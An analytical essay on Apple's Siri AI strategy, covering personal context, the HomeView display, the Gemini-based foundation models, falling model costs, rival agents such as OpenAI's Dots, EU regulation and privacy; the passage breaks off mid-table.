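Apple could fairly reply that pasting works only when people know which facts matter and where to find them. In this case they would probably remember the dinner and forget the message about the table. An assistant that searches everything might find that message, which would be worth more than saving a minute of copying. But to search for the sister's message, the assistant has to infer that a restaurant's policy could affect the choice of flight, and that takes a fairly good model.

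Many everyday problems are like this. A parent comparing two school places or trying to understand a hospital letter needs help that draws on both their own documents and careful reasoning. Such requests may be rare next to "what time is my train?", but they are the ones where a better answer matters. The first premise is plausible if we count all requests equally, but much weaker if we weight them by importance.

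### Rivals that can read the same mail

Apple's devices hold a user's mail and calendar, but usually not the only copy. If a user has Gmail, the flight number is also on Google's servers, and other assistants can look there with the user's permission. Anthropic let users connect Claude to Gmail and Google Calendar in April 2025. OpenAI began offering similar connections to paying ChatGPT users that August.

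Google needs no outside connection for its own services. Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature draws on the user's information in Google's apps, and Singh describes Gemini combining it with what is on a Pixel's screen. That is very close to Apple's description of Siri AI.

Apple still has advantages on the iPhone. Other companies' apps can ask for permission to see photos and calendar entries, but Apple doesn't let them read the user's Messages history. They also can't follow what is on the screen and act across apps the way Siri AI can. The restaurant a friend recommended in a text therefore shows Apple's advantage better than the hotel number in an email. A user can give ChatGPT a screenshot of the text, but must first find the text, which is the task they needed help with.

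Apple also benefits from people's reluctance to set things up. Many phone owners will never connect a mail account to a chatbot, so they will default to an assistant that already has access. But the first users of Siri AI did have to set it up, because upgrading the iPhone's software didn't switch it on. They had to find Siri in Settings and join a waiting list, as TechRadar explained in September.

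InternetUA warns that Apple's advantage could shrink as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gain deeper access to operating systems and personal data. They already have much of that access for mail and calendars, at least when people are willing to connect their accounts. Siri AI's lead is strongest in Messages and on-screen content, where Apple controls access.

### A display that several people share

A phone normally has one owner, so Siri AI can interpret "my flight" as the owner's flight. HomeView sits in a kitchen or a hallway, where any of several people could say "my flight", so it has to identify whose personal context to use.

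HomeView tells people apart mainly by face, although Apple's HomePod speakers have recognized up to six voices since 2019. It uses the person's own iPhone or iPad as a second check before showing messages and calendar entries. Apple also keeps each person's private messages off the shared screen, according to Gizchina's *Apple HomeView Has a Great Screen and Weak Siri* (2026), a round-up of the first reviews.

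Even with these checks, HomeView may fail to recognise someone who lives there, or it may show one person's information to another. Making the checks stricter reduces the second mistake but increases the first. Apple seems to have leaned towards strictness, which is sensible for a screen that guests walk past. As a result, a member of the household standing in front of the display can get the answer a stranger would get. Apple warns on its support pages that HomeView may not recognise people in sunglasses.

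Reviewers liked the HomeView device itself. Steele's *Apple HomeView review* (2026) found it versatile and convenient for jobs around the home, and Wilmot's review of the same title (2026) called it "so much more than just another smart display". In TechRadar's *I lived with two Apple HomeViews for 8 days*, the reviewer, who kept one in the kitchen and another on a wall, ended up reaching for the iPhone less.

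Joanna Stern reviewed Siri AI much more harshly. According to Gizchina, Stern found that it failed at household tasks with several steps. It also wouldn't open Stern's front door, even though the display recognised Stern's face. Caution is defensible here, because recognising a face may be enough to justify showing a playlist but not unlocking a house. But at one point Siri AI also said that it had no camera, which was false. Apple told Stern that an update in December should fix the problem.

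Tom's Guide compared HomeView's Siri AI with Gemini and Alexa+, Amazon's rebuilt assistant. Siri AI gave shorter answers and couldn't finish some of the tasks. When asked about an Audrey Hepburn film set in Rome, it returned a list of Christmas movies, an error that personal context wouldn't have prevented. The film is *Roman Holiday*, so Siri AI may have identified the title and then searched for holiday films.

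These results are worse than the ones from the phone, where *The New Siri AI* put general knowledge first among the assistant's strengths. Some of the gap could be due to different testers asking different things, and more of it to the missing phone. Gizchina reports that Steele found Siri AI gets worse and falls back on general answers when the user's iPhone is out of range.

At that point Apple's argument works against it, because without the iPhone, HomeView has to compete on general knowledge and household tasks, where early reviews put it behind Google and Amazon. Guests and family members with Android phones always face this limitation. So does a child without an iPhone who asks when Dad's train gets in, because the answer is on the phone Dad has with him.

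Even perfect recognition would leave some household questions unanswered. Answering "What are we doing on Saturday?" properly means combining two or more people's calendars, and perhaps not mentioning the entry that says "buy birthday present". A shared family calendar, which Apple has offered for years, handles the simple version of this without any AI. In harder cases the assistant also needs tact, and the more it knows about everyone in the house, the more chances it has to get it wrong.

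## Using Google's models instead of building the best one

Apple can be relaxed about trailing the leading AI developers only if it can get a good enough model with someone else's help. Google is providing that help for Siri AI, but it is also one of Apple's main competitors, since it makes Pixel phones, the Android operating system and the Gemini assistant.

### The agreement of January 2026

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement a "multi-year collaboration" to base the next generation of Apple Foundation Models, the models behind Apple Intelligence, on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple's stated reason was that, "after careful evaluation", it had found Google's technology to be the most capable foundation (Google, 2026). Apple apparently chose Google for the strength of its models, even though it would rather customers didn't choose an assistant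 that way.

Apple and Google have not disclosed the terms of the deal. Apple declined to discuss them with CNBC, and Google referred CNBC to the joint statement, according to Daring Fireball (2026). The only public figure for the price comes from Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026), which cites Bloomberg's late-2025 report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. The companies have described the deal's length only as "multi-year."

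They didn't say whether the deal is exclusive either, so outsiders don't know whether Apple may work with another developer at the same time. Nor do they know whether Google has promised Apple its newest models as soon as it has them. The second question probably matters more, because Google could do Apple a lot of damage by holding back its best models for a year, even without ending the deal.

### Why Siri AI is not Gemini

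Joswiak addressed the most common misunderstanding, that Siri AI is the Gemini app repackaged, in a June interview with Trevor Long of the technology site EFTM, *Apple's Greg JOZ Joswiak talks the new Siri AI, Parental Controls* (2026). He said some people assumed this because Google "has a lot of things named Gemini". According to him, Apple used some of the outputs of Google's frontier model to create "entirely new models".

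The confusion was understandable, since the education company DeepLearning.AI had headlined its report on the January deal *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*. After Apple published technical details in June, MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* drew the same distinction as Joswiak. It described the server models as Apple's own, trained on proprietary data and then "refined" with data from Google's frontier models.

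Developers call this general method distillation. They have a strong model answer a very large set of questions, then train another model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the answers. The second model gains much of the first one's ability on similar questions and costs far less to run, though it rarely matches the first on every kind of task.

Joswiak is right about what matters to most users, since someone who talks to Siri AI isn't using a Google product. But "entirely new" describes only the models, not where their ability comes from, and Siri AI probably wouldn't be this good without Google.

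Apple describes a family of five models, "custom-built in collaboration with Google":

| Model | Where it runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | General tasks, with 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's most capable devices | Expressive voices and dictation, with 20 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Most server requests |
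| ADM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools |

All five models began from what Apple calls a common initial foundation before Apple specialised them. Apple trained them on TPUs, AI chips designed by Google, using public, licensed and synthetic data but no private user data. It then refined them with worked examples and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for better answers. Apple doesn't specify whether the common foundation started from Gemini's own parameters or whether Gemini contributed only its outputs. The January wording fits either, and the difference would affect how easily Apple could leave Google.

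Google contributes most to handling the hardest requests. Cloud Pro, the model used for them, is the only one of the five that Apple doesn't run on its own chips.

In Apple's tests, graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answers to those of the 2025 server model on 64.7% of prompts, and preferred the older model's on only 8.7%. But Apple compared its models only with one another, so these figures don't measure how far Siri AI is from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction with text answers by only about 10% over AFM 3 Cloud, which suggests that a stronger model makes a modest difference on the typical request. However, Apple chose both the prompts and the graders, and an average can hide large gains on the few difficult requests.

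### What Apple builds and what it buys

John Ternus defended the deal by saying that Apple builds only the parts where it can make a real difference. Apple has always bought important parts from other companies, including iPhone screens from Samsung, its biggest rival in phones. InternetUA overlooked this when it saw his defence as a telling change for a company that had spent decades trying to control its hardware and software.

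Apple has also replaced suppliers when it thought it could do better. The Mac ran on processors from Motorola, then from IBM and Motorola, and then from Intel starting in 2006. In 2020 Apple began moving the Mac to chips of its own design. Ternus, who now defends using Google's models for Siri, made much of his name in that transition. He oversaw the redesign of the whole Mac line around the new chips, according to The Next Web's *John Ternus built Apple’s hardware for 24 years*, which calls the change "one of the most successful platform shifts in computing history".

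Both decisions can follow from the same principle. Apple knew exactly what its laptops needed and designed chips to suit, and customers noticed the longer battery life. It has no comparable head start in general language ability. Its contribution is fitting the models to its devices, as with AFM 3 Core Advanced. A phone normally has to hold an entire language model in its working memory, which limits the model's size. Apple keeps this one in the phone's much larger flash storage and loads between 1 and 4 billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time. Flash is too slow to swap parameters for every word, so the system picks a set for each request and updates it only occasionally while answering. A company that designs both the phone and its chip should be good at solving this kind of problem.

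Ternus's principle fits Apple Maps less well. The iPhone used Google's maps until 2012, when Apple replaced them with its own. Google's Android phones then offered spoken turn-by-turn directions, which the iPhone's map app lacked. Apple's replacement misplaced towns and landmarks so badly that Tim Cook apologised and suggested using competitors' maps in the meantime. Apple had built a clearly worse product because it was no longer willing to depend on a rival for maps.

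Apple may be able to keep buying language models for decades, as it does with screens, or it may end up building its own, as it did with maps. That depends largely on how many companies can supply a good enough model and at what price.

### Why a good enough model may become cheap

Ternus has not claimed that Apple is waiting for AI to get cheaper. When Steven Levy of Wired raised the idea that Apple was cleverly sitting out the spending on frontier models, Ternus did not endorse that view or the opposite one, that Apple is hopelessly behind. *Apple’s New CEO Isn’t Worried About Siri Falling Behind on AI* (Blake, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Everyone has an opinion. I really like where we're at."

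The case for using Google's models assumes that most everyday requests need a certain level of ability and gain little from more. If the price of that level keeps falling, a company that waits can buy for very little what the first companies spent heavily to develop. Once every company can buy a model that good, the model is no longer a reason to prefer one assistant to another, and building one would go against Ternus's principle.

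The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an answer that costs 30 cents today would cost about 2.3 cents in a year (30 ÷ 13) and 0.18 cents in two (30 ÷ 169).

Those fractions of a cent matter at Apple's scale. Joswiak told Long that people use Siri more than 2 billion times a day. If every request cost as much as one of these answers, Apple's yearly bill would look like this:

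| | Cost per answer | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 cents | $219 billion |
| After one year | 2.3 cents | $17 billion |
| After two years | 0.18 cents | $1.3 billion |

The real bill is much lower, because setting a timer takes hardly any computing and the phone handles many requests itself. But the table shows why a company with this many users might prefer to be two years late.

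The 13-fold figure is a limited guide to Siri AI. It covers the cost of using a model, not of training one. It is also for a fixed task, while assistants are taking on longer tasks. An agent may need dozens of calls to the model to book a trip, compared with one to answer a question about the weather. If a typical request comes to need 13 calls instead of one, the extra calls will cancel out a year's fall in price.

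### What Apple spends and what its rivals spend

Apple's budget is consistent with waiting, however Ternus describes the strategy. Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to $740 billion. Apple spent about $12.7 billion on property and equipment in its financial year to September 2025. The other four spent about $410 billion in calendar 2025, roughly 32 times as much. Even if Apple doubled its spending in 2026, Amazon's planned spending would be more than eight times as high.

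The comparison exaggerates the difference in what the companies spend on their own AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent computing to other companies, and Apple is one of Google's customers. When Siri AI sends a difficult request to Cloud Pro, the request runs on equipment that counts towards another company's capital spending. Meta is perhaps the fairest comparison because it mostly builds for its own consumer products, but its 2026 budget is still about 11 times Apple's 2025 figure.

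If the reported $1 billion a year is right, Apple's payments to Google equal less than a tenth of Apple's own small capital budget. That looks like a bargain, provided customers want what AI models could do last year.

### Expectations rise too

Waiting is a problem because what counts as "good enough" changes. Few people in 2022 expected a phone to summarise a long email thread, but people now complain when one does it badly. If expectations rise as the best models improve, Apple will have to keep buying newer, more expensive capabilities.

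How much this hurts depends on how far behind the best models ordinary users are willing to be. If prices fall 13-fold a year, waiting a year to offer what the best models can do now cuts the cost to a thirteenth of today's. Waiting six months cuts it to a little over a quarter, and waiting three months cuts it to about half.

Apple's own management may not think people will wait. In November, three weeks after the TIME profile, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported on a confidential meeting in which Ternus told Craig Federighi to speed up Apple's software plans and move quickly beyond obligatory improvements to Siri. According to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Bericht*, a Swiss summary of Gurman's newsletter, Ternus is frustrated that Apple doesn't pursue AI as urgently as its competitors. Federighi has run Apple's AI work since John Giannandrea left at the end of 2025, and Gurman portrays him as a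 sceptic, worried about privacy and security among other things. This is one journalist's account of a private conversation and should be treated with some caution. If it is accurate, Ternus is less content with where Apple is than he told Levy a couple of weeks earlier.

A better model doesn't help with some everyday tasks, such as finding a hotel confirmation number, once an assistant can do them reliably. Explaining a hospital letter or rebooking a cancelled flight around a family dinner has no such obvious limit. The falling-cost argument is strong for simple errands but fairly weak for problems like these.

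### A supplier that is also a rival

Two days after Apple presented Siri AI, Olson (2026) warned in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* that Apple risked depending too much on a competitor and giving it leverage. Google could ask for more money when the agreement comes up for renewal. If the contract allows it, which nobody outside the companies can confirm because they haven't seen it, Google could also temporarily reserve its newest models for Pixel phones and its own assistant, or restrict what Apple may do with their outputs.

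Apple is less exposed to losing Google as a supplier than it would be to losing the supplier of a physical part. If Samsung stopped delivering screens, iPhone production would soon suffer. A model that Apple has already trained and runs on its own chips should keep working unless the contract forbids it, though it would become outdated. Cloud Pro is the exception because it runs in Google's data centres.

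Google also has something to lose if it pushes Apple too hard, because it values its place on the iPhone highly. In 2022 it paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine in Safari, according to documents from the US antitrust case against Google. That is about 20 times the reported yearly price of the AI deal.

Apple's previous AI partnership still ended badly. The German broadcaster DW reports that Apple agreed in 2024 to build ChatGPT into the iPhone, then sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging theft of trade secrets. One observer told DW that even if Apple built its own AI technology, for now it depends on someone else.

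### Everyday AI and the frontier behind it

Joswiak's "lunatic fringe" remark seems at odds with his praise for Google in June, when he told Long that Google's people had been "fantastic partners" and had developed "incredible frontier models". Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, openly aims to build AI as capable as humans in every area. If the fringe includes companies pursuing superintelligence, Apple's main AI supplier is at least close to being part of it.

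Apple can use Google's models and still aim Siri AI at everyday people without contradicting itself, just as a carmaker can use racing technology in a family car. But Apple's pitch plays down work that Siri AI depends on. Siri AI, which can find a parent's school-trip email, learned part of its skill from a model that exists because Google tried to build the best one.

The falling price of models also depends partly on other companies' spending. Chips and training methods are improving, but models also get cheaper because developers train them on the outputs of expensive ones. Apple can wait for frontier models to become affordable as long as other companies keep paying to develop them. Those companies show no sign of stopping in 2026, though $740 billion a year is hard to sustain without large profits. If the spending collapsed, Apple would have lost less than anyone else, but it would need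 to find its next improvement elsewhere.

### Switching, mixing or building

Apple's first reply is that it can change suppliers. Its customers talk to Siri, not Gemini, so they wouldn't need a new app or new habits. But the change would be harder for Apple than dropping ChatGPT from the old Siri, because Google's contribution is inside the models, and Apple would have to retrain and retest up to five of them to replace it. Apple would also have few top suppliers to choose from, and it is suing one of them.

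Using several suppliers would spread the risk. Apple already divides the work among five models, and it could in principle make one with Google's help and another with Anthropic's. This would strengthen its negotiating position, but Apple would have to do more testing, and the assistant might behave differently from one request to the next. It would also only work if the agreement with Google isn't exclusive.

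How well either option works, like how much waiting saves, depends on how capable a model ordinary users want. If they are content with last year's ability, several companies can probably provide it and Google can't charge much. If they want something close to the best, only a few companies can provide it, and Google gains bargaining power at the same time as the bill grows.

Apple could also train its own models without Google. It already has the researchers and much of the method, although TIME considers the models Apple trains itself far from the best, according to iMagazine. Apple has the money, having spent around $90 billion buying back its own shares in its 2025 financial year, but time may be an obstacle. Apple first put a processor it had designed in an iPhone in 2010, and in a Mac ten years later. It bought Intel's modem business in 2019 to rely less on Qualcomm, and sold its first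 phone with an Apple modem in 2025.

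## Whether people will reach AI through Apple's devices

Personal context and Google's models are both ways of making Siri AI good enough, but John Ternus also has an argument that would hold even if Siri AI turned out badly. In TIME's paraphrase, which Heer quotes, if other companies build superintelligence, "users will still want to talk to it on Apple devices".

Greg Joswiak's answer about OpenAI's hardware plans, "We don't feel threatened", is part of the same argument. Christoffel reported it on 15 October, the day the profile appeared. To come between Apple and its customers, OpenAI would have to sell them another device to use ChatGPT on, and Joswiak thinks Apple's integration would make the better product.

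Andrew Chow warned in the same profile that Apple could be left behind if superintelligent AI transforms industry and society. That could happen even if Ternus is right that people will reach AI through Apple's devices. In the 1990s, most people reached the internet through a phone company's wires, but the phone companies did not end up owning search or online shopping.

Apple needs three things to be true:

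1. People will keep using a personal device, such as a phone, as their main way to AI.
2. That device will be Apple's.
3. The company that makes the device will keep enough of the money or the control.

The remark in TIME covers only the use of Apple's devices, not money or control, which determine whether the fallback is worth anything to Apple.

### Phones as the main way to AI

Ternus had made the case for the phone in September, at his first keynote as chief executive. Popa (2026) reports in *Apple's ideal AI device turns out to be the iPhone* that he listed what a purpose-built AI gadget should have: a constant connection, a good screen, cameras and microphones, a long-lasting battery and an easy way to work with other devices. He then said the iPhone was already that device. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman thought Ternus had no other argument to make, since Apple had no revolutionary new mobile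 product to show. That may well be why he said it, but the list is still sensible.

The record of gadgets meant to free people from their phones supports him. Two former Apple employees founded Humane, a startup that began selling the AI Pin in April 2024. The pin cost $699, and people wore it on their clothes and talked to it. Reviewers found it slow and unreliable. Within a year, Humane had switched off the service behind it and agreed to sell most of its remaining assets to HP for $116 million.

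ChatGPT spread through phones people already had. OpenAI released the mobile app on the iPhone in May 2023, two months before the Android version. Appfigures, an app analytics firm, estimated that people had spent about $2 billion in the two apps by August 2025. OpenAI doesn't break down its user total by device, so the iPhone's share of ChatGPT use is unknown, but the app's place at the top of Apple's download chart suggests it is large.

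Some people still want to use their phones less. Heer points out that the TIME list honouring Apple's folding iPhone also includes the Brick and the Dumbphone 2, two products that help people put their smartphones away. An AI that needed little attention would suit these people. Ternus's list describes a device for talking to an AI and showing it things, with much less about an AI that mostly works alone.

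### Whether the device will be an iPhone

Apple had 2.5 billion active devices in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). But roughly seven in ten smartphones worldwide run Android, so most people will reach AI on another company's device whatever Apple does. Ternus's claim makes more sense as a prediction that Apple's existing customers will stay.

iPhone owners have good reasons to keep using iPhones. Their photos, message history and purchases are on the phone, and an Apple Watch is little use without one. They also don't need to switch phones to use ChatGPT, because it works on the iPhone.

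Relying on ChatGPT makes it easier to leave the iPhone. A person who moves from an iPhone to a Pixel loses Siri AI but can get ChatGPT's history and connections back by signing in. Twelve days after Joswiak's remark, OpenAI extended those connections to Apple's services. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Access Your iCloud Mail and Calendar* (2026) reports that ChatGPT can search and send mail from an iCloud address and add or change calendar events. A former iPhone owner could presumably keep using both through ChatGPT on an Android phone.

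Gene Munster, an investor who covered Apple for years as an analyst, told Fortune that if Apple doesn't reinvent itself, "somebody's going to come out with something 10 times better". Munster expected this to happen slowly. Ternus's example of superintelligence makes the danger greater. It assumes that such an AI would leave the electronics industry unchanged, but a superintelligence would presumably be good at designing phones, chips and operating systems. It would have more trouble with factories, suppliers and shops, which take years to establish, so Apple's skill at manufacturing might protect it for longer than its skill at design.

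### What Apple lets other assistants do

Ternus's fallback also depends on how well a rival's AI works on an iPhone, and Apple decides much of that. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run as ordinary apps. A user can put them on the home screen and set the Action button on recent iPhones to open one. The apps can also use the microphone and camera if the user gives permission.

Apps like ChatGPT can't completely replace Siri. The iPhone's software normally suspends an app soon after the user leaves it, so ChatGPT can't listen for its name the way Siri does. It also can't access Messages. If the user shares the screen during a voice conversation, ChatGPT can see it but can't press anything on it.

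The side button shows that some of these limits are Apple's choice rather than a technical necessity. In December 2025, when a new competition law took full effect in Japan, Apple began letting iPhone users there set the button, which it had reserved for Siri, to open another company's voice assistant. It didn't offer that option in other countries at the time.

The more Apple restricts rival assistants, the better Siri AI looks beside them. But if a rival's AI became far better than Siri AI, customers would want it to work properly on their phones, and each restriction would give them a reason to buy another company's phone. Apple would then have to loosen its rules to keep Ternus's prediction true.

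### What European law demands

The European Union has partly taken this decision away from Apple. Its Digital Markets Act, which sets extra duties for very large platforms, has applied to the iPhone's operating system since March 2024, and the European Commission later extended it to the iPad's. The law requires Apple to give other companies free access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. Apple may take measures to protect the system's security only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

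In March 2025 the Commission spelled out what this means for nine features, mostly for watches, headphones and other accessories. For instance, Apple has to let other makers' products show iPhone notifications and pair as easily as AirPods do. Apple challenged the decision in court. It had complained in December 2024 that Meta had made 15 requests for access, more than any other company, and that granting them all could let Meta read a user's messages and emails.

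None of the nine features is an AI assistant, but the principle could apply to one. If Siri AI can read messages and see what is on the screen, OpenAI could ask for the same access. The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google must do on Android for AI services that compete with Gemini.

This probably explains which Apple devices lack Siri AI in Europe, although Apple named no law. The Commission has applied these duties to the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad, which lack the assistant there, but not to those of the Mac and Vision Pro, which have it. The Apple Watch, which depends on an iPhone, also lacks the assistant.

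OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that its agents would be available across the European Economic Area. An iPhone owner in Lyon can therefore hand work to an OpenAI agent but can't use Siri AI on the same phone. That makes Europe a fairly good test of Ternus's fallback. If people there keep buying iPhones without Apple's assistant, they are doing what he predicts. Apple's accounts won't show this clearly, because their Europe region also includes India, the Middle East and Africa.

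### Who gets the money when the AI is someone else's

The iPhone brought in about $210 billion in the 2025 financial year, half of Apple's revenue. If someone buys a new iPhone and uses only ChatGPT on it, Apple has still made the sale.

Apple may also get a share of the subscription. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, and Apple's standard commission on App Store subscriptions is 30% in the first year and 15% after that. Apple therefore earns $72 in the first year from a customer who subscribes in the app, and $36 in each later year. It gets no share when someone subscribes on OpenAI's website. In April 2025, a US judge made subscribing that way easier by ordering Apple to let apps send customers to their own sites to pay.

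These sums are small compared with the price of a phone, which suggests that Apple can afford to let OpenAI have the subscription as long as people keep replacing their iPhones. The Week's *John Ternus* quotes CNBC describing Apple's strategy similarly, as a bet that people will run AI on Apple's products.

Apple's bargaining power depends on how many companies have the AI that people want. If five companies had equally good AI, each might pay for the best place on the iPhone, as Google pays to be Safari's default search engine. If only one company had it, that company could bargain with Apple over terms or favour its own device. TIME's paraphrase refers to "other companies" in the plural, which is the better case for Apple. But one company could also take a clear lead in superintelligence, and owning the device would then be worth much less.

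### An agent that works all day and reports once

OpenAI's Dots agents, launched on 29 September, are a hard case for Ternus because they need so little from the phone. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Always-On 'Dots' Agents to Rival Meta's Muse* (2026), each Dot has its own cloud computer with a web browser, can work around the clock and connects to more than 4,000 apps.

At first, individual customers needed the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, to use the agents. Sam Altman told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that the agents took a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would show how people used them. On 2 December OpenAI added them to the $20 Plus plan at no extra cost, citing better efficiency. The title of *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the change as a move against Meta, whose Muse agent also works on a computer in the cloud.

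Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). It's hard to call that many people a fringe, though they are under 3% of the two countries' population, and setting up an account doesn't mean relying on an agent every day.

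OpenAI gives the example of a customer who bought a television a few weeks ago. The Dot detects that the price has dropped by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy and prepares a refund request, which it sends once the customer approves. OpenAI's computers do all of this work, while the phone only displays a message and registers the customer's tap. A $150 Android phone would do that as well as a $1,000 iPhone, and most of the qualities in Ternus's description of the ideal AI device would go unused.

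Even the tap doesn't have to happen on a phone. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026), so people should be able to reach them from any computer with email. Ortiz adds that Dots can sign in to websites with ChatGPT's password manager or with 1Password. A Dot that can use a shop's website doesn't need the shop's iPhone app or the app actions that Siri AI relies on.

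Ternus doesn't accept that agents will make apps and new products unnecessary. IT之家's *拒绝被AI绑架！苹果新掌门特努斯的“硬核”产品宣言* (2026), a Chinese summary of his interview with Wired, reports his view that creating products is deeply human and personal. He expects AI to become a basic part of Apple's products, like chips, screens and batteries.

He has a point, because much of what people do on their phones isn't an errand. They want to look at their holiday photos, call their sister and watch football themselves. A cloud agent could handle the refund, and its user would still have good reason to want a good screen and camera. Apple would probably still sell the phone, but it would have little control over the AI, and the ability to use AI would no longer be much of a reason to choose the more expensive phone.

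### A speaker or glasses from another company

Joswiak dismissed the threat from OpenAI's own device. It comes from io, the hardware startup of former Apple chief designer Jony Ive, which OpenAI bought for $6.5 billion in 2025. *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a portable speaker with a camera, a battery and parts that move to make it seem alive. It would control appliances, answer messages and learn about its owner from their emails. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) gives an expected price of $300 to $400, at least as expensive as HomeView.

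In July, OpenAI still planned to show the device in 2026 and release it in 2027 despite Apple's trade secrets lawsuit, according to *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026). Gurman's latest report, from 6 December, still gives 2027 as the release year. He now expects people to use the speaker mainly through Dots, according to *OpenAI首款AI硬件曝光* (IT之家, 2026). A Dot could then work in the cloud and report aloud through a speaker in the kitchen, without an iPhone.

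Ulanoff (2026), in *Relax, Apple, OpenAI's rumored AI smart speaker plans are no threat*, sides with Joswiak and thinks the device sounds terrible. Apple's accounts support the milder claim that the speaker would threaten little of Apple's revenue. Apple's watches, AirPods and home products together brought in about $35.7 billion in the 2025 financial year, as Herrera reports, which is less than 9% of its revenue. A speaker that stays at home would compete with a fraction of that, and its owner would still want a device with a screen and a camera when away from home.

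Home speakers are a good place for OpenAI to start, however. Mohit Agrawal of Counterpoint Research told Herrera that most of those in use are cheap devices that can't run AI themselves and are "ripe for replacement". Agrawal meant this as good news for Apple, but OpenAI could sell to the same households. TechSpot reports that OpenAI plans the speaker as the first in a family of devices and hopes eventually to build one that can replace the smartphone. Joswiak is probably right not to worry about a doughnut-shaped speaker in 2027, but his answer is much less convincing when applied to what OpenAI might sell in 2032.

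Glasses are the more serious rival to the phone because people wear them outside and can ask about a building or a menu without taking out a phone. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's glasses, sold more than 7 million pairs of smart glasses in 2025. For now the glasses usually rely on a phone for their connection and set-up app, so an iPhone owner who talks to Meta's AI through them is still using an Apple device, but doesn't see Apple's part in it and isn't using Siri.

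Apple's answer is to make its own glasses. Popa reports that they could arrive in 2027, as could AirPods with cameras, and that everything Apple is building depends on the phone. That dependence could work very well for iPhone owners, but it leaves Apple with no comparable product if another company's glasses stop needing a phone.

### Apple Pay and Netflix

Apple has been here before with other companies' services, and it kept control of one and lost another.

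When Apple launched Apple Pay in 2014, it let no other payment service use the iPhone's contactless chip. Banks had to join Apple Pay to offer contactless payments on the iPhone, and they reportedly paid Apple 0.15% of credit card purchases in the United States. In Australia, four banks asked the competition regulator for permission to bargain together for access to the chip, but the regulator refused in 2017. Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest, gave in and joined Apple Pay in January 2019. The banks already had their customers' money and trust, but customers wanted to pay with their iPhones, and only Apple could allow that.

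In films, by contrast, Apple lost its early lead. Its iTunes store sold about 65% of the films that Americans bought as downloads in 2012, according to the research firm NPD. Netflix was already offering a monthly subscription that worked on televisions, games consoles and rival phones as well as on Apple's devices. At the end of 2018 Netflix stopped letting new customers subscribe through its iPhone app, so Apple earned no commission on them. People still watched Netflix on iPads, but by then Apple had very little power over the service or share in its income. Apple didn't start its own subscription service for films and series until late 2019.

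The two differed because contactless payment needed a chip that only Apple controlled, while Netflix needed a screen and a connection, which anyone could supply.

By that standard, Dots look a lot like Netflix, since they run in the cloud and customers can pay OpenAI directly. An assistant that reads a friend's restaurant tip in Messages, or follows what is on the screen, is closer to Apple Pay. Apple can keep control of that kind of AI for as long as regulators let it deny rivals the same access. It kept the payment chip to itself in Europe for about ten years, until July 2024, when it made a binding commitment to the European Commission to open the chip to rival payment services there, free of charge.

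## Privacy, restraint and the backlash against AI

Apple defends its control over Messages and the screen mostly as a way to protect its customers' privacy. Andrew Chow, whom Heer quotes, also mentions privacy when he summarizes the pitch in TIME as a "modest but personalized and privacy-preserving form of AI". "Modest" could mean that Apple's model is weaker than the best ones, or that Apple wants it to do only everyday jobs, but neither meaning explains what happens to customers' email.

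### Weak, unambitious or private

People can treat even a weak model as a companion. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that mostly turned people's sentences into questions. His secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. A very strong model can be used for dull work, such as sorting a hospital's appointment letters.

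The old Siri showed that a weak assistant can still compromise privacy. In 2019 The Guardian reported that Apple's contractors were listening to Siri recordings, including some of medical appointments and couples having sex. Apple apologised and stopped keeping recordings unless users agreed. In 2025 it agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over accidental recordings, without admitting wrongdoing.

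The developer with a Mac Studio is the reverse case. Conversations with a large model running at home can stay entirely within the home, but the owner can still fall in love with the model.

In practice, ability trades off against privacy because harder requests go to larger models on servers. Someone who wants help with a confusing hospital letter is more likely to need a server than someone setting a timer, and has much more to lose if the data leaks.

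### Where a request goes

In June, Craig Federighi and Greg Joswiak gave an interview to Laurie Segall, host of the podcast Mostly Human. iDrop News' *Apple's Line in the Sand* quotes Federighi on the difference between the information on an iPhone and what Apple knows. He said the user's data "stays on your phone" and "Apple doesn't get to know any of this stuff".

The first of those statements is too simple, because some requests go to servers, where Apple promises only that nobody can keep the data or look at it. How much a user has to take on trust depends on where the request ends up:

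| Where the request runs | Who runs the machines | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| On the iPhone | The user | Apple's software |
| Apple's servers | Apple | Apple's software, chips and data centres |
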